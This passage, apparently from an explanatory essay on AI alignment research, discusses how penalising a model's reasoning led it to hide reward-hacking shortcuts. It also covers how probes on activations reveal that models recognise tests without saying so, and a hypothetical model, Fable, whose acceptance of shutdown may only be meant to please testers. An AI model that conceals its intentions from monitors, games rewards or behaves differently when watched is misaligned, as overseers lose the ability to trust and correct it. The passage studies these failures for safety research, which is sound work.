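Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11.2 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less often. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported a similar result, in which penalising "bad thoughts" led a model to hide its intentions without stopping most of its misbehaviour.

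If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the reasoning is also produced under constraint, and clean reasoning is no better evidence of good ends than good behaviour is. Developers can avoid penalising the reasoning, as both companies recommend. They may also be able to train models to be more open about what influences their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught a model to admit when a hint had influenced it, then rewarded it in training for wrong answers based on hints. Only 6% of its responses were undetected shortcuts, compared with 88% without the first step. The model still took shortcuts, but a reader could see most of them.

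### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine *activations*, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They often use a *probe*, a simple program that learns to sort activations into two groups. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could distinguish tests from real use, although nobody had trained the models to make that distinction. The probes also classified existing deception tests as artificial, so the models may be able to recognize that these tests are artificial.

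A probe can detect something that a model leaves out of its answer and reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of all six models it studied distinguished tests from ordinary use. Yet more than 93.9% of the 3,000 responses from each model contained no sign that the model thought it was being evaluated, so researchers who relied on the responses alone would have concluded that the models rarely noticed tests.

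The probes in that study had to separate 100 real conversations from 100 items in an honesty test. Because the two sets differ in more than being real or artificial, a probe might respond to the style or subject of the text instead. In some layers of some models, the probes did worse than chance. Even a probe that perfectly detected whether a model recognises a test would not reveal the model's goals, since a model with good goals could recognise one too.

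To learn what a model's ends are, researchers would have to change the internal signal and see whether the model's conduct changed. Suppose they could suppress Fable's recognition of tests without damaging the rest of the model, and then gave it the same choices about credits. If it stopped accepting shutdown to keep strangers running, its earlier generosity was probably meant to please the testers. If it still accepted shutdown, that explanation would be much less likely.
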